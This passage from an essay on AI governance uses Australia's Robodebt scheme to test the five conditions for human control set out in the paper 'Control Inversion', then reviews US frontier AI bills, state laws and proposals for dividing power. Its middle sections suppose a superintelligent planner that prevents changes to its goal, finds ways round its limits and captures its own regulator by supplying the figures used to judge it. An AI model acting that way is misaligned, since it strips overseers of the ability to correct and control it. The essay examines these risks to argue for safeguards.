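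By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that later investigated it. But the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Tribunals had repeatedly ruled against the method, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt and left the method in place for everyone else. The New Daily (2023) reported that officials also ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal.

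The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme ran for about 53 months, 35 of them after the end of 2016, when the problem was already public knowledge. If the debts were raised at a steady pace, about A$1.1 billion of them came in those 35 months, so a faster decision to stop would have helped much more than faster detection.

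The government settled a class action in 2020, refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$971 million in costs to government agencies, A$112 million in compensation and A$30 million for the inquiry. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. These costs total about A$1.59 billion, excluding refunds. Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years. More than half the people who shared the first compensation received less than A$300. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

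Finding someone responsible also took years. A sealed chapter of the inquiry's 2023 report referred some people for possible civil or criminal action, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In 2024 a separate investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

A similar failure in Britain ended much faster. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how the government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic, and how it marked down students from disadvantaged schools. Ministers abandoned the algorithm four days after the A-level results came out in August 2020. All the students had received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' estimates. Robodebt's letters went out one at a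 time, and many recipients probably thought they owed the money.

### Five conditions for controlling an AI planner

Robodebt's software did nothing to keep itself running, but a much more capable system might. The paper *Control Inversion* sets five conditions for meaningful human control and argues that people could not meet them with a superintelligent AI. The table applies these conditions to Robodebt and to a superintelligent single optimiser.

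| Condition | Robodebt | Superintelligent planner |
|---|---|---|
| People can understand it | Yes, it divided by 26 | They could read its explanations but not check them |
| People can change its goal | Yes | Only if it could not or would not prevent this |
| It stays within set limits | Officials could have enforced the legal ones | Only until it found a way round them |
| People can override its decisions | Yes, one debt at a time | Only the few they had time to review |
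| People can shut it down in an emergency | Yes, on any day | Perhaps, if the country could manage without it |

The paper first argues that people trying to control the system would be working against something faster and better at strategy than they are, and that it would eventually win. Its second argument is that even if the system shared human values perfectly, people would be too slow to direct it. The planning board that considered 400 recommendations a year would see about one in 900,000 of the decisions made by a planner that took a million a day. The third argument is that competing companies and countries will keep giving AI more authority and skimp on controls.

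The second argument is the strongest because it doesn't require guessing the AI's aims. The first depends on the system having aims that human control would frustrate, which is plausible for a planner with one broad objective but less so for Drexler's services. People might also use trusted AI to check the planner's work, but they would need a way to know which AI to trust.

A single optimiser doesn't have to be superintelligent to meet all five conditions. A mediocre planner that met them could do enormous harm if the people who could stop it didn't want to. Robodebt met all five and ran for nearly three years after the criticism began. None of the conditions concerns who is responsible.

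Shutting down a planner could also cost more than leaving it alone. Suppose its mistakes cost a country $1 billion a week, and ministries would need ten weeks to take over its work. If missed deliveries and payments cost $40 billion in each of those weeks, the shutdown would cost $400 billion. It would save money only if the mistakes would otherwise have continued for nearly eight years. If the ministries had kept enough trained staff to take over within a week, that period would fall to 40 weeks, but keeping those staff would look wasteful in every year when nothing went wrong.

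An AI planner that sets hospital budgets would probably set its regulator's budget too, and would supply most of the figures the regulator used to judge it. It could therefore capture the regulator without bribing or threatening anyone.

If a single AI ran society, regulators would have only one system to inspect. While the AI it would need is still being built, they would have only a few companies to inspect, because only a handful can afford to build *frontier AI*, the most capable general models. The strictest tier in one bill before Congress would have covered roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A government can inspect five companies much more easily than the millions of employers who might automate a job.

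### The law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but members have put forward three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
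|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for harm and limits on how fast AI improves |

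The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest towards preventing a single AI from running society. It would let a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research, the most likely route to one company getting far ahead. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Companies could face civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

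The draft's biggest weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. That is a long wait if Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover within a year is even roughly right.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns the fifth condition of control. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The requirement is sensible and probably easy to meet at an early stage. It would help less once other people had copies of a system, or once hospitals and power stations could not run without it.

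The federal government already influences releases without any of these laws. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group in the summer of 2026 at the government's request, and released it widely after the administration agreed. But this vetting is voluntary, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small for systematic testing. More money alone would not be enough, because some of the methods needed are missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a blueprint for federal rules on these grounds, saying that its main requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not exist yet.

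Three states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

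AI safety laws such as California's do more to help people notice a dangerous model than to help officials stop one, and they are not meant to deal with lost jobs. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If ten thousand firms each hired two fewer clerks, the economic damage could exceed $1 billion, but the definition would not cover it because no single incident caused it.

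Congress came closer to jobs policy in June 2026, when Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, a broad draft that included workforce development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which concerned frontier developers. It took up only one part of the earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

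The United States and China have also made statements about human control. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump called for joint guardrails without giving details, and that China said in its own account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had put a narrower promise in writing, that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

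Keeping such promises would reduce the danger of an AI that acts against everyone's wishes. But "human control" doesn't specify which humans. A president who ran the country through obedient AI would be keeping the promise, and the three bills in Congress would do little to prevent this because they mainly regulate the companies that build AI. The bills might even give such a president more leverage, since the official who could block a company's model would work for the president. That risk seems worth taking if courts can quickly review the official's decisions, because if no one had the power to block a model, the company alone would decide.

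The July version of the FRONTIER Act also left out simple systems. Its lowest tier covered developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, so it would not have covered a system like Robodebt, whose rule could fit in a spreadsheet. After the Robodebt inquiry, Australians had a better proposal for such cases, which was to give a public body the power to monitor automated decisions, whatever technology makes them.

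### Dividing power

Rules for developers don't settle who should hold power once AI is in use. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose dividing it among people, the state, enterprises and AI. They count an AI system as an actor when others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily avoid it. By this standard, the town's dairy order software is a tool, but a single optimiser would certainly be an actor.

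Each group has some means of restraining the others. People can vote, strike or shop elsewhere, and states can tax companies or break them up. Companies control how AI is built and lobby the state. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to strengthen these checks in the spirit of James Madison, who helped design the US constitution so that no branch of government could rule alone. Their proposals include:

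- a local right to refuse an AI system, after a public assessment of its effects
- a human override for decisions with high stakes
- an expiry date for any authority given to AI, unless lawmakers renew it
- oversight bodies that can demand documents
- a ban on AI in some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims
- publicly owned AI, so that citizens and governments do not depend on companies for all of it

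The expiry date may be the most useful of these measures against lock-in. The mildly bad policy did 2 points of harm a year, or 400 in total on average. If its authority expired every five years and lawmakers refused to renew it half the time, it would last ten years on average and do 20 points of harm. Publicly owned AI could help a planning board by giving it a second plan to compare with the first.

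Local vetoes suit narrow deployments better. A town could keep AI out of its benefits office, but if it barred a local insurer from using AI, the insurer might move its remaining work to the next town.

Calling AI an actor could give officials and companies something to blame. In the Robodebt case, blaming the software would have been very convenient for several people. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say they are describing how AI functions and do not want to make it a legal person. But they leave the details of who answers for an AI's mistakes to later work, so their plan does not yet pass the third test.

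A harder objection is that Madison's system depends on groups that need each other. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that an agent with a large enough strategic advantage can make formal checks irrelevant. Gradual disempowerment could weaken the same checks more slowly. Labour policy is therefore part of the defence against a single AI running society, although governments usually assign the two to different ministries. Even an expiry date on the AI's authority works only if someone else can still run the country.
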